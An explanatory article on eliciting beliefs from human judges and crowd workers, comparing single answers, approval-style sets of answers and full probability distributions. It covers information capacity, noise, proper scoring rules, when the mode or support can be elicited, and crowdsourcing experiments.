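# Asking human judges for one answer, several answers or a full set of probabilities: information, effort and noise

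## What is being asked when a judge gives one answer, several answers or a set of probabilities?

Belief elicitation is the practice of asking people what they think is true, or likely to come true, in a form that someone else can use. Meteorologists state the chance of rain, central banks survey experts about inflation, experimental economists ask a player to guess what an opponent will do, and builders of machine-learning datasets pay crowd workers (people who do small tasks online for a fee) to label photographs. The people who answer are often unsure, so whoever writes the question has to decide how much of that doubt to ask about. They can ask for the single most likely answer, every answer that might be right, or a probability for each possible answer. Here, a judge is the person who answers, whether an expert, a survey respondent or a crowd worker, and the report format is the form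 that the answer must take.

In principle, a full set of probabilities is the most informative response, because anyone who has it can work out both the most likely answer and the list of possible ones. Shah, Zhou and Peres (2015) acknowledge this in *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing*, but point out that stating a whole distribution takes crowd workers much more time and effort, and the results are often noisier.

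### Three reports of one belief

Suppose a crowd worker sees a photograph of a big cat behind long grass and must choose among four labels. She thinks it is a leopard with probability 0.55, a jaguar with probability 0.30 and a cheetah with probability 0.15. She is sure it is not a lion, so that label has probability 0. These four probabilities, which add up to one, make up her belief.

The mode of the belief is the answer she thinks most likely: leopard. The support is the set of answers she gives some chance: leopard, jaguar and cheetah. The full distribution is the list of four probabilities. Knowing both the mode and the support is not enough to recover the full distribution. A judge who is 98% sure of leopard and gives jaguar and cheetah 1% each has the same mode and support as the crowd worker. So does a judge who is close to guessing and gives leopard 34% and the other two 33% each.

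A quantity needs slightly different handling. Suppose a judge gives probability 0.15 to next year's inflation rate being between 1% and 2%, 0.55 to it being between 2% and 3%, 0.30 to it being between 3% and 4%, and 0 to any other rate. The support is now a range, from 1% to 4%. The full distribution is a curve over all values, but in practice judges usually fill in preset intervals, or bins, as here. The mode is harder to ask for, because the chance that inflation is exactly 2.5000% is practically zero. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides on experimental economics, therefore asks for the most likely interval of a chosen width.

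The judge's best guess depends on the width of the interval within which a guess wins. Assume that the judge spreads the probability of each bin evenly across it. The most probable interval one point wide is then 2% to 3%, so a judge who wins a prize for any guess within half a point of the truth should say 2.5%. The most probable interval two points wide is 2% to 4%, which holds 0.85 of the probability, so if the prize goes to any guess within one point, the same judge with the same belief should say 3%.

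All of this assumes that people have beliefs as exact as 0.55. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) calls a forecaster "precise" only if their true belief fits a single probability distribution. The crowd worker might not be precise in this sense. She may know only that leopard is the best guess and that lion is impossible. She could then name a mode and a support truthfully, but she would have to make up some of the numbers to give four probabilities.

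### How much a report could carry

A crude way to compare the formats is to count the different reports a judge could give. With four labels, there are 4 possible single answers. Each label is either in a set or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible sets, or 15 without the empty one. The number of full distributions depends on how finely the judge may divide the probability. In steps of 5%, she has 20 units to share among the four labels, which she can do in (23 × 22 × 21) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 1,771 ways. The base-2 logarithm of each count converts it to bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

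| Report format | Report in the example | Possible reports | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | leopard | 4 | 2 bits |
| A set of answers | leopard, jaguar, cheetah | 15 | about 3.9 bits |
| Probabilities in steps of 5% | 0.55, 0.30, 0.15, 0 | 1,771 | about 10.8 bits |

Finer steps increase the last figure without limit. Steps of 1% allow 176,851 distributions, or 17.4 bits. There is reason to doubt that this figure measures what a judge knows, since nobody learns more about a photograph because the form has room for more digits.

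A format's capacity is the most the asker can learn from an answer. The asker learns less than that if nearly every judge says leopard, because one more "leopard" adds little. A more serious shortfall occurs when judges report digits that don't reflect anything they know. Shah and colleagues cite the psychologist George Miller's 1956 paper for the claim that people can typically tell apart at most about seven states. If the crowd worker could tell apart only seven levels of probability, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, she would have 84 different distributions to choose from, or 6.4 bits. She would still complete a form in steps of 5%, but the remaining 4.4 bits would carry none of her knowledge.

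Something like this seems to have happened in *Truthful Information Elicitation from Hybrid Crowds* (2021), a forecasting experiment whose topics included new Covid-19 cases in the United States. Participants chose between two options, chose an interval and gave an exact number, then said which of these answers came closest to their best estimate. Some gave inconsistent answers. The researchers suspected that many of them knew only which option or interval was right and gave an exact number because they had to. They therefore excluded inconsistent participants only if those participants had picked the exact number as their best estimate. The researchers' explanation is a plausible interpretation of the inconsistency, but they did not measure it.

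In *Efficient Elicitation Approaches to Estimate Collective Crowd Answers* (Chung, Song and colleagues, 2019), some crowd workers had 100 tokens to divide among five labels for the emotion in a face. That format can hold about 22 bits, compared with 2.3 for a single label, but it was not the most accurate format in the experiment.

### Noise, bias, scores and comparisons

Noise is the part of a report that would differ if the same judge judged again or a similar judge took over. Bias is error in the same direction across reports, so averaging does not remove it. Suppose the crowd worker sees the same photograph on three days, having forgotten her earlier answers, and puts the chance of a leopard at 0.60, 0.70 and 0.65, although her belief is 0.55 throughout. Her errors are 5, 15 and 10 percentage points. Their average, 10 points, is the bias, and the scatter around that average is the noise.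 In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman says that the mean squared error equals the bias squared plus the noise squared. Here, 116.7 = 100 + 16.7. Asking her a hundred times and averaging her answers would remove nearly all of the 16.7 but leave the 100 unchanged.

Kahneman also points out that noise shows only in a collection of judgements, so an organisation can measure it without knowing the right answers. It can give the same case to several employees who do the same job and look at the spread. Executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the actual figure was around 55%.

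Random error can also produce bias. The crowd worker's probability for lion is 0, so random slips can only raise it, and its average ends up above 0. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) explains several biases in probability judgement as the result of random errors in recall. If a judge misremembers one case in ten as its opposite, they will on average report 0.10 for something that never happens and 0.54 for something with probability 0.55. Averaging over many judges does not remove this bias.

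Formats also differ in whether they require numbers. A score, or cardinal report, is a number that the judge gives to one item on a scale, such as 55 out of 100 for "leopard". A comparison, or ordinal report, is a choice of which of two items has more of some quality, such as whether an image is more likely to show a leopard or a jaguar. A judge needs only comparisons to name the mode. She can compare the most likely label so far with each remaining one, which takes three comparisons for four labels. A full distribution is a set of scores that must add up to one. A score from 1 to 10 can carry up to 3.3 bits and a comparison at most 1, but Shah and colleagues point to experiments in which people's scores were far noisier than their comparisons.

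### Paying for the truth

A judge may also report something other than her belief because it pays more. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) shows this with a weather forecast, and the same arithmetic works for the photograph. Suppose the asker pays the judge, in dollars, the probability she gave to the label that turns out to be correct. If she reports her belief, she expects 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 41.5 cents. If she claims to be certain of leopard, she expects 55 cents. An asker who uses this rule will therefore receive four probabilities that identify only the mode of her belief.

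A proper scoring rule is a payment rule under which a judge expects to earn most by reporting the true belief. The best-known example is the quadratic rule. Glenn Brier introduced it in 1950, when he was looking for a way to score forecasts that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, recount. The rule charges the judge the squared distance between her report and the truth, where the truth is 1 for the correct label and 0 for every other. *Scoring Rules*, an online text on forecasting, simplifies this to:

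score = 2 × (probability reported for the correct label) − 1 − (sum of the squares of all reported probabilities)

For an honest report the sum of squares is 0.415. The judge scores −0.315 if the animal is a leopard, −0.815 if it is a jaguar and −1.115 if it is a cheetah. Weighting these by her own beliefs gives an expected score of −0.585. If she claims certainty in leopard, she scores 0 when she is right and −2 when she is wrong, so she expects −0.90. If she refuses to commit herself and reports 0.25 for everything, she gets −0.75 whatever the animal is. Honesty beats both, and it beats every other report too. Write p for her belief about each label and q for what she reports. Her expected score is then:

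(sum of p²) − 1 − (sum of (p − q)²)

The report enters only through the last term, which is zero when q equals p for every label and costs her something otherwise.

Under the quadratic rule, the amount a judge can expect to lose by misreporting depends on how far her report is from her honest probabilities. Neyman notes that adding 2 to every score keeps it from going negative. If the scores are then paid in dollars, the honest report earns an expected $1.415 and the claim of certainty $1.10. But a judge who nudges leopard up to 0.60 and jaguar down to 0.25 loses only 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, or half a cent. The rule therefore gives her a strong reason not to claim false certainty, but little reason to avoid small errors. Payment can give the crowd worker a reason to report honestly without making her any better at telling 0.55 from 0.60.

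The derivation also assumes that the judge cares only about her expected payment. People who dislike risk may report more even probabilities than they believe, to avoid a very bad score. Healy describes a common solution, which is to let the score set the judge's chance of winning a fixed prize instead of the amount she is paid. This works only if people treat an event they believe is 60% likely as interchangeable with a lottery that wins 60% of the time.

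Paying a judge to report the mode is simpler. The asker offers a fixed prize for naming the correct label, and the judge does best to say leopard, which she thinks has a 55% chance of being correct. Economists call a feature of a belief elicitable when some payment rule makes reporting it truthfully the judge's best choice. The mode is elicitable, but it is much harder to design a payment rule for the support.

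### One judge's belief and a group's answers

Many askers want the group answer distribution, which is the share of a large group that would give each answer, rather than the belief of any one judge. Chung and colleagues wanted this distribution for photographs of ambiguous faces, and used 50 single labels for each of 40 images as their standard.

A belief and a group answer distribution can consist of the same numbers but describe different situations. If 100 judges all hold the crowd worker's belief about the big cat and someone asks each of them for one answer, all 100 say leopard. The group answer distribution is then 100% leopard, although every judge sees a 45% chance of being wrong. In a divided group, 55 judges might be certain of leopard, 30 certain of jaguar and 15 certain of cheetah. That group's answer distribution is 55%, 30%, 15% and 0%, the same numbers as the crowd worker's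 belief, but none of its judges has any doubt.

Single answers recover the group answer distribution in both cases, but they don't show whether anyone was unsure. Full distributions show how unsure each judge was, but their average is 0.55, 0.30, 0.15 and 0 for both groups, which is badly wrong as a prediction of how the unsure group would answer. The asker could fix this by counting each judge's most probable label, but would then be collecting four numbers from each of 100 people and using only one label from each.

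What counts as noise also depends on the target. Disagreement between judges is a nuisance if the aim is to find out which animal is in the photograph, but it is the thing to measure if the aim is to learn how opinion divides. Kahneman defines noise as unwanted variability for much the same reason, and says in Nesterak's interview that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical.

Estimating how a group's answers are distributed takes many judges if each gives only one answer. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) uses a standard statistical bound for this type of problem. With four possible labels, the bound requires about 1,015 judges to estimate every label's share within five percentage points with 95% confidence. With only 50 answers, the estimate of a true share of 55% has a standard error of about seven points.

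One way to save labour is to ask each judge about the group. In half of the conditions in their experiment, Chung and colleagues told workers to annotate the emotion "as you think". In the other half, they told workers to imagine 100 crowd workers choosing one value each, and to estimate what those workers would select. This second instruction asks for one judge's belief about how a group's answers are distributed, which Healy, in *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, warns is more complicated than it looks. A judge might think it most likely that 55% of people would say leopard, and still give some chance to 40% or 70%. Her belief about the share is a distribution over values from 0% to 100%, and a question that asks only for "the share" doesn't specify whether she should give its mode, median or mean. The probability that one randomly chosen person would say leopard is a single number. In theory,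 a standard formula, the binomial distribution, links that number to her belief about the share. Healy cites work by Leo and Stelnicki which found that people's beliefs do not follow the formula, and recommends asking about the one random person.

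## What does naming the single most likely answer reveal, and what does it hide?

A crowd worker who names leopard as the most likely label reveals that she thinks no other label is more probable. With four labels to choose from, she must think leopard is at least 25% likely and each other label at most 50% likely. The asker learns nothing else about her belief. A worker who thinks leopard is 55% likely and one who thinks it is 95% likely give the same answer, although the first expects to be wrong nine times as often.

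Naming only the most likely answer does no harm if the asker just wants to file a photograph under one label and all mistakes are equally bad, but the information it leaves out matters if the asker has to decide which photographs to show to a second judge.

The loss of detail also gives some protection against noise. A worker who is 95% sure an image shows a leopard could misjudge that probability by 40 percentage points and still name leopard. But a worker who gives leopard 34% and two other animals 33% each might name a different animal from one day to the next.

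### Regions of belief

Borgwardt and Frongillo (2017), in *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation*, use the example of a forecaster who must choose among sun, rain and snow. Each possible belief about tomorrow's weather is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty of sun, rain or snow. The middle of each side is an even split between two outcomes, and the centre gives one-third to each of the three. Three straight lines from the centre to the middle of each side divide the triangle into equal regions, one around each corner. A forecaster whose belief lies in the region around the sun corner should answer "sun", so the answer shows which region the belief is in but not the exact probabilities.

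Other multiple-choice questions divide the triangle differently. Suppose a correct forecast pays $1, and the asker adds the option "not sure", which always pays 70 cents. The forecaster then maximizes her expected payment by naming an outcome only if she gives it a probability above 0.70. This divides the triangle into three small triangles at the corners and a hexagon in the middle. The question separates a belief of 0.55 from one of 0.95, though a risk-averse forecaster may choose "not sure" even at 0.80.

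Only some divisions of the triangle can go with a payment that rewards the truth. Lambert and Shoham showed in 2009 that the regions must form a power diagram, and that any power diagram will do. To draw one, choose a point for each answer, called its site, and give each site a number, called its weight. Then assign every belief to the site for which this quantity is smallest:

(squared distance from the belief to the site) − (weight of the site)

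If all the weights are equal, each belief belongs to the region of its nearest site. Raising the weight of one site enlarges its region and shrinks neighbouring ones, but the borders stay straight. Placing sites with equal weights at the three corners gives the regions for the mode.

Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, give a short proof. Write p for the forecaster's probability of each outcome and s for the site's coordinate for that outcome. The squared distance between belief and site is then:

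(sum of p²) − 2 × (sum of s × p) + (sum of s²)

The sum of p² is the same for every site, so it has no effect on which site wins. The rest is a weighted sum of the forecaster's probabilities plus a constant, which is exactly the form of an expected payment. The asker can therefore turn any power diagram into a payment rule. An answer with site s and weight w should pay, when a given outcome occurs:

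2 × (the site's coordinate for that outcome) + w − (sum of s²)

The argument also runs backwards, from any payment rule to a power diagram.

For the mode, the sites are at the corners and every weight is 1. The formula then pays a fixed prize of 2 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A judge's expected payment is the prize multiplied by her probability for the answer she gives, so she maximizes it by naming the mode.

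The prize for a correct answer must be the same for every label if the worker is to name the one she thinks most likely. Suppose the asker wants to find more jaguars and pays $2 for a correct "jaguar" but $1 for any other correct label. A worker who thinks the animal is 55% likely to be a leopard and 30% likely to be a jaguar expects 55 cents from answering "leopard" and 60 cents from answering "jaguar", so she should say "jaguar" even though she thinks a leopard is more likely. According to Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, the fixed prize is essentially the only rule that works for the mode of a discrete belief.

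### Questions that no payment can make truthful

If we try to recover the missing confidence by asking forecasters whether they are sure or unsure about tomorrow's weather, no payment based on that weather can make honesty their only best policy. To reward honesty, the payment must make "sure" the best answer both for a forecaster who is certain of sun and for one who is certain of rain. Expected payments are averages weighted by probability, so "sure" is then also a best answer for any belief between those two. A forecaster split evenly between sun and rain would therefore lose nothing by saying "sure".

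The restriction loosens when the asker can observe more than one outcome from the same source. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017) shows that two observations are enough to reward a judge for saying whether a distribution over three outcomes is close to even, far from even or in between. This suits questions about groups, such as whether a group is united or divided over the big cat. The asker can pick two members at random and pay the judge $1 for answering "united" if both members choose the same label, or 50 cents for answering "divided" whatever they choose. A judge who expects the group to split 55%, 30% and 15% puts the chance of a match at 41.5%, and should answer "divided" because it pays more on average.

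Straight borders are necessary when there is one observation, but they are not sufficient. Consider a question with these options:

- sun has at least a 50% chance
- sun has less than a 50% chance, and rain is more likely than snow
- sun has less than a 50% chance, and snow is more likely than rain

When the chance of sun is exactly 50%, the sun and rain options must have the same expected payment if rain is more likely than snow, and the sun and snow options must have the same expected payment if snow is more likely. Two expected payments that are equal along part of a straight line are equal along all of it, so all three options have the same expected payment whenever the chance of sun is 50%. The difference between the expected payments for rain and snow can then depend only on the chance of sun, so it cannot reward the forecaster for knowing which of the two is more likely. The asker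 can avoid this problem by asking two questions with separate prizes. For less obvious cases, Borgwardt and Frongillo provide an efficient algorithm for testing whether a set of regions is a power diagram.

An asker might also keep the simple question and add a payment for stating confidence in the answer, but this can reward a deliberately wrong answer. Suppose a correct label pays $1, and a quadratic rule pays up to $3 for an accurate probability that the label is correct. If the crowd worker honestly gives her best label and her 55% confidence in it, she expects 55 cents for the label and $2.26 for the confidence, or $2.81 in all. But she is sure that the animal is not a lion, so she can answer "lion", report 0% confidence and collect $3. Lowering the maximum confidence payment to $1 removes the incentive in this case, because she then expects $1.30 for answering honestly and only $1 for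 answering "lion".

### The most likely value of a quantity

A fixed prize for an exact hit is useless for a continuous quantity, because a judge has practically no chance of winning it. Heinrich proved in 2014 that no other rule works either if the judge's belief may be any probability curve, including one with sudden jumps.

A very narrow peak can determine the mode while holding almost no probability. Suppose a judge spreads 99.9% of her belief evenly over inflation rates from 0% to 10% and puts the remaining 0.1% in a spike at 8% that is one-thousandth of a percentage point wide. Her probability density is about eleven times as high at the spike as elsewhere in the range, so her mode is 8%. Moving the spike to 2% would move the mode by six percentage points but barely change what she expects.

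Few people hold beliefs like that, and Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler addressed the objection that real beliefs usually have a single smooth peak. They proved that the mode is not elicitable even when the judge's belief must be a continuous curve with a single peak. Suppose a rule did elicit the mode, and a judge's belief is almost flat between 1% and 4%, with a very slight peak at 2%. Her expected reward must be higher for reporting 2% than for reporting 3%. If the slight peak is at 3% instead, the order must reverse. As the peak flattens, both differences shrink, so under a completely flat belief the two reports must have the same expected reward.

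The same reasoning applies to every interval that contains both 2% and 3%. The average payments for the two reports must match over the interval from 2% to 3%, and over the one from 2% to 3.1%. They must therefore also match between 3% and 3.1%, and over any other piece outside the original interval. Further steps extend this to outcomes between 2% and 3%. The rule would have to pay the same for both reports at almost every inflation rate, so it would give the judge no reason to prefer the truthful one.

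The Bank of England's 2019 *Inflation Report* gave a mean, a median and a mode. An asker can score the mean by its squared error and the median by its absolute error, but has no equivalent score for the mode. This matters for checking forecasts as well as for paying judges.

### Paying for a near hit

The usual substitute is to pay a prize for any guess within some distance of the truth. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (Dearborn and Frongillo, 2018) explains that this elicits the midpoint of the most probable interval of the chosen width. That midpoint can depend heavily on the width, as in the inflation example, where the best guess moved from 2.5% to 3%. Narrowing the interval brings the midpoint closer to the mode but makes the prize harder to win.

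Dearborn and Frongillo tested narrow intervals on a curve with its mode near −2 and a slightly lower peak near 2. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew 10,000 values from the curve and found the interval that contained the most values. When the intervals were 0.2 wide, the one they found was closer to the mode than to the other peak in only 447 trials, and narrower intervals did no better.

The simulation concerns estimates from data, and a judge who already knows her own belief doesn't need to draw samples. But it also shows how little incentive she would have to name the true mode. A judge who held this belief would win about 4.1% of the time by guessing the higher peak and 4.0% by guessing the lower one. With a $1 prize, choosing the higher peak would raise her expected winnings by about a tenth of a cent.

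No rule elicits the variance of a belief directly, but an asker can elicit the mean and the average of the squares, then calculate the variance from them. Dearborn and Frongillo also ruled out this workaround for the mode. They proved that no fixed number of such well-behaved summaries is enough to calculate the mode for every smooth belief with a unique highest point. In practice, the asker can divide the quantity into bins and offer a fixed prize for naming the right one. This makes the question discrete again, but the asker learns only the bin.

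### When the asker never sees the quantity

All of these rules assume that the asker eventually learns the true value. Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues (2023), in *Elicitability*, study cases where the asker sees only data related to that value. In their example, a drug company has a belief about the fraction of people a new drug helps. The regulator can never observe that fraction, but can test the drug on a few people and base the payment on the results.

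With one test subject, the regulator can elicit only the company's mean estimate. One company might be certain that the drug helps 50% of people, while another thinks there is a 60% chance that it helps 30% and a 40% chance that it helps 80%. The most likely fraction is 50% for the first company and 30% for the second, but both expect the single test to succeed with probability 0.5, so they expect the same amount from any payment based on its result. Two test subjects would let the regulator elicit the variance too. If the fraction can take any value, no finite number of subjects is enough to elicit the mode or the median.

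Azrieli and colleagues proved more generally that, for a parameter with a finite list of possible values, data that can be used to elicit the mode can also be used to elicit the full distribution. If the data could not separate two different beliefs, we could form two new beliefs by adding a little of their difference to a belief that gives every value the same probability, or subtracting a little from it. Adding moves the mode to where the difference is largest, and subtracting moves it to where the difference is smallest. The data cannot separate these new beliefs either, even though their modes differ, so no payment based on the data could have elicited the mode.

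The median therefore does much worse here than in the usual setting, where the asker sees the true value and can pay according to absolute error. The result matters when an asker wants to know what share of a large group would say "leopard" but will question only a handful of its members. She can reward a judge for reporting the mean of the judge's belief about that share, but not for reporting the most likely share.

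### Paying for closeness or for a hit

When the asker sees the true value, the same judge can give different answers under two payment rules that both seem to reward accuracy. *Choosing the Best Incentives for Belief Elicitation* (Canen and Chakraborty, 2022) compares a prize for a guess within a few points of the truth with a payment that falls with the square of the error. If the judge's belief has a single peak, the best guess under the prize is close to the mode. Under the squared penalty, the expected loss is the variance of the belief plus the squared distance between the report and the mean, so the judge should report the mean.

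In one example, a person is unsure what share of others will join a protest. She thinks the most likely share is 14.2%, but her belief has a long tail of higher values, which pulls the mean up to 27.3%. When she learns that the share is 17%, her most likely value rises to 17% and her mean falls to 17%. A researcher who paid for near hits, which elicits the most likely value, would record that she had become more optimistic about turnout, while one who used the squared penalty, which elicits the mean, would record that she had become more pessimistic.

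Canen and Chakraborty applied this to a 2019 experiment in Hong Kong by Cantoni and colleagues, who paid students 10 Hong Kong dollars for guessing planned protest attendance to within two percentage points, then told them the actual share. Students who raised their estimates became less likely to protest. Cantoni and colleagues concluded that people stay at home when they expect others to turn out, contrary to many theories of protest. But those theories concern the mean of a person's belief, and the payment rewarded students for reporting something near the mode. Canen and Chakraborty fitted belief curves to the data and estimated that over a third of the students would have moved their means in the opposite direction from their reports.

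The fitted curves are assumptions, because one number before the news and one after it cannot determine the shape of a person's belief. The reanalysis therefore shows only that the conclusion could reverse. If the students' beliefs were symmetric with one peak, the mean and mode would be the same and the original interpretation would hold.

### What people give when asked for a best guess

Many surveys ask for a prediction but pay nothing for accuracy. Canen and Chakraborty point out that theory then gives no reason to expect people to report one summary of a distribution rather than another. Kröger and Pierrot (2019), in *What point of a distribution summarises point predictions?*, showed participants the distribution behind a series of random draws and asked for their best guess of the next draw. Most answers were close to the mean, the median or the mode, and the majority of those matched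 the mode. Only 5% of forecasts seemed to be based on a percentile, such as the median, while almost 60% were based on a numerical value, such as the mean or the mode.

A companion experiment tested whether different wording would change this. In *Comparison of different question formats eliciting point predictions* (2019), participants were asked for a guess for the next draw, a guess as close as possible to the next six draws, the mean of the next six, or their median. Most guesses stayed near the mode even when one guess had to cover six draws, although guesses near the mean or median became more common. Participants moved their answers towards the mean or median when the question named it, and those with better number skills or more experience did so more precisely.

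Because the participants could see the distribution, the experiments separate how people summarise a belief from how they form one. A survey respondent has to do both. Number skills did not explain which summary people chose when asked only for a guess, so differences in ability don't seem to be the only reason their answers varied. Two judges with the same belief about the Hong Kong protest could give best guesses of 14% and 27%, and the asker could not tell that they agreed.

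## Can judges be asked to mark every answer they think possible?

A judge's best guess leaves out the other answers the judge thinks possible, and those answers can settle a question that best guesses leave open. Shah and colleagues give the example of two crowd workers who see the same picture. One thinks it shows a cheetah or a leopard, and the other a cheetah or a jaguar. If each may give only one label, they might say "leopard" and "jaguar". The vote is then tied between two animals, and each worker has ruled out one of them. If they can mark every label they think possible, cheetah gets two marks, and leopard and jaguar get one each.

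Voting theorists call this approval voting, because voters may approve of as many candidates as they like. Shah and colleagues quote the psychologist Clyde Coombs, who observed in 1953 that people taking multiple-choice exams often eliminate some wrong answers and then guess among the rest. Coombs proposed a method similar to approval voting, in which people cross out every answer they consider wrong and get credit for partial knowledge.

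The method helps in the big-cat example because neither worker has ruled out the right answer. It also depends on workers making the effort to rule labels out. A worker who gets the same pay for any response can mark all four labels without thinking about the question. Shah and colleagues therefore mix in questions whose answers the asker already knows, without telling workers which ones they are, and base a bonus on the responses to them.

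### Why no bonus rewards the exact support

Suppose there are only two labels, leopard and jaguar. A worker who is certain of leopard should mark only leopard, so a correct single mark must pay more than marking both. Say a correct single mark pays $1, marking both pays 90 cents, and missing the right label pays nothing. A worker who thinks there is a 1% chance of jaguar should mark both, but she expects to earn more, 99 cents, by marking only leopard.

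Raising the payment for marking both to 99.9 cents would persuade this worker, but not one whose doubt is below 0.1%. Any gap between the two payments leaves some doubts too small to be worth reporting, and without a gap the certain worker has no reason to leave jaguar out. A fine for missing the right label reduces the problem, but no finite fine removes it. Shah and colleagues prove that the same obstacle exists for any number of labels and questions. The set of labels a worker thinks possible changes abruptly when a probability rises from zero to slightly above zero, while expected payments change only gradually.

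### A bonus that works above a threshold

Shah and colleagues get around this by assuming that a worker's probability for a label is either zero or greater than some threshold that the asker knows. The threshold must be below one divided by the number of labels, so that the assumption also covers a worker with no idea of the answer.

Shah and colleagues defend the assumption with Miller's claim that people can tell apart only about seven states. Even if that is right, the asker still doesn't know what the lowest non-zero level is, or whether it is the same for everyone. Asking workers for that level may not help, since they also warn that the numbers people give are noisy and don't always match their beliefs.

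Under their rule, the worker starts with the full bonus and loses a fraction of it, equal to the threshold, for each wrong label she marks. She gets no bonus if she leaves out the right label. The table shows the expected payment from one checked question with a $1 bonus for the crowd worker from the earlier example, who gives leopard a probability of 0.55, jaguar 0.30, cheetah 0.15 and lion 0.

| Labels marked | Chance of including the right one | Expected bonus, threshold 0.10 | Expected bonus, threshold 0.20 |
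|---|---|---|---|
| leopard | 0.55 | $0.55 | $0.55 |
| leopard, jaguar | 0.85 | $0.765 | $0.68 |
| leopard, jaguar, cheetah | 1 | $0.81 | $0.64 |
| all four | 1 | $0.729 | $0.512 |

With a threshold of 0.10, her best choice is to mark exactly the three labels in her support. With a threshold of 0.20, the assumption fails because her belief in cheetah is above zero but below the threshold. She should then mark only leopard and jaguar, and an asker who relies on the assumption will wrongly conclude that she has ruled out cheetah.

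Shah and colleagues show which labels the rule rewards a worker for marking when beliefs can take any value. The worker should add labels from most to least probable, as long as each new label's probability, divided by the total for all marked labels including the new one, is above the threshold. Jaguar accounts for 0.30 of 0.85, or 35%, so the worker should mark it at either threshold. Cheetah accounts for 15% of the total, so the worker should mark it only at the 0.10 threshold.

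The answers a judge marks can show something about her confidence that a full list of the answers she thinks possible would not. With a threshold of 0.10, the judge who thinks the same three answers possible as the crowd worker, but is 98% sure of leopard, expects to earn 98 cents for marking leopard alone and 81 cents for marking all three, so she marks only leopard.

The rule can also treat labels differently when the judge thinks they are equally likely. Suppose her probabilities are 0.34, 0.28, 0.19 and 0.19, and the threshold is 0.20. She expects 51.8 cents from marking three labels and 51.2 cents from marking four, so she should mark only one of the two 19% labels.

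A lower threshold picks up labels that workers think less likely, but it also weakens their reason to rule anything out. At a threshold of 0.01, the crowd worker expects 98 cents for marking three labels, and someone who marks all four without looking gets 97 cents. Checking more questions helps, because the deductions multiply. With five checked questions and a threshold of 0.10, marking everything earns 21% of the bonus, while a careful worker who is as unsure about each picture as our crowd worker expects 35%. With a threshold of 0.01, however, marking everything still earns 86%. Shah and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, no other rule that rewards workers for marking exactly the labels they think possible pays as little for marking everything.

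### Marking every answer above a chosen probability

The asker can drop the assumption about small beliefs by asking instead which labels the judge thinks are more than, say, 20% likely. Shah and colleagues provide a rule for this too, which amounts to paying $1 if the right label is among those marked and charging 20 cents for every mark. The crowd worker expects to gain 35 cents by marking leopard and 10 cents by marking jaguar, and to lose 5 cents by marking cheetah, so she should mark only the first two. Adding a fixed payment can keep the total from going negative.

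Whether a worker should mark a label now depends only on that label's probability, so the asker knows what a mark means and two equally likely labels get the same treatment. The only exception is a label with a probability of exactly 20%, which the worker neither gains nor loses by marking. Shah and colleagues prove that no rule can avoid this exception. Their analysis covers cut-offs below one half. With a cut-off of one half or more, at most one label can qualify, so the question becomes a request for one answer with the option to skip.

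### What crowd workers did

Shah and colleagues tested the threshold rule in three experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Over 200 workers took part in each. They identified languages from written text, animals in photographs, or textures in photographs. Everyone received 10 cents plus a bonus, and chance decided which of four conditions each worker faced:

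- one label per question, with a fixed amount added to the bonus for each correct answer
- one label or a skip, with a cut in the bonus for each skip and no bonus after a wrong answer
- any number of labels, with the same bonus whatever the answers
- any number of labels, with the threshold rule

When workers could mark several labels, they marked two or three in more than 40% of responses. The researchers then compared the fixed bonus with the threshold rule on the number of labels marked and whether the right one was among them. The two conditions differed in all three experiments, with p-values from 0.000025 to 0.0062. These values may overstate the evidence, because the test treated every response as independent even though each worker gave many. The difference also shows only that the payment rule changed the answers. The experiments could not show whether the marked labels matched the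 workers' beliefs, because nobody knew what those beliefs were.

Shah and colleagues call the experiments preliminary and say that workers may need months to understand a new payment rule. Feedback was mostly neutral, with no complaints about the format or the payment. The researchers did not test whether combining several workers' sets identifies the right label more often than combining single answers, so the advantage in the cheetah example remained theoretical.

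Allouche, Lang and Yger (2021) later used the same data to compare ways of combining sets, in *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting*. They expected workers who marked fewer labels to know more. To check, for each set size, they divided the share of sets containing the right label by the size. The result, which is the chance that a label drawn at random from a set is correct, fell as sets grew. But some fall is almost inevitable with this measure. If single marks are right 60% of the time, pairs would have to contain the right label 120% of the time to score equally well, which is impossible.

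The more useful test was whether giving smaller sets more weight improved the final labels. One rule divides each worker's vote equally among the labels they marked. Suppose one worker marks only jaguar and two others mark the three other labels. A plain count puts jaguar last, with one mark against two for each of the others, but the weighted rule puts it first, with 1 vote against 0.67. This rule was slightly more accurate than plain counting on all three datasets, especially with few workers.

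Another of their rules estimates a worker's reliability from how many labels the worker marks. When there are six labels to choose from, a mark counts strongly for a label if the worker marks two, has no weight if the worker marks three, and counts against the label if the worker marks four. The rule clearly beat plain counting for animals and languages, but not for textures. Allouche and colleagues note that such rules can fail if many poorly informed workers are overconfident and mark one label while the experts express doubt. Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Is Approval Voting Optimal Given Approval Votes?*, study workers who must each approve a fixed number of options, and find that plain counting is usually, but not always, the best method. None of this work compares sets with single answers, and a fair comparison would also have to account for the time each takes.

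### When several answers are right

A judge may mark two answers without being unsure. One judge may be certain that a face in a photograph shows both fear and surprise, while another thinks it shows one or the other but doesn't know which. Both would mark the same two labels. The asker therefore needs to specify whether judges should mark every label that might be the right one or every label that fits. The payment rules above work only with the first instruction, because they require a single right answer.

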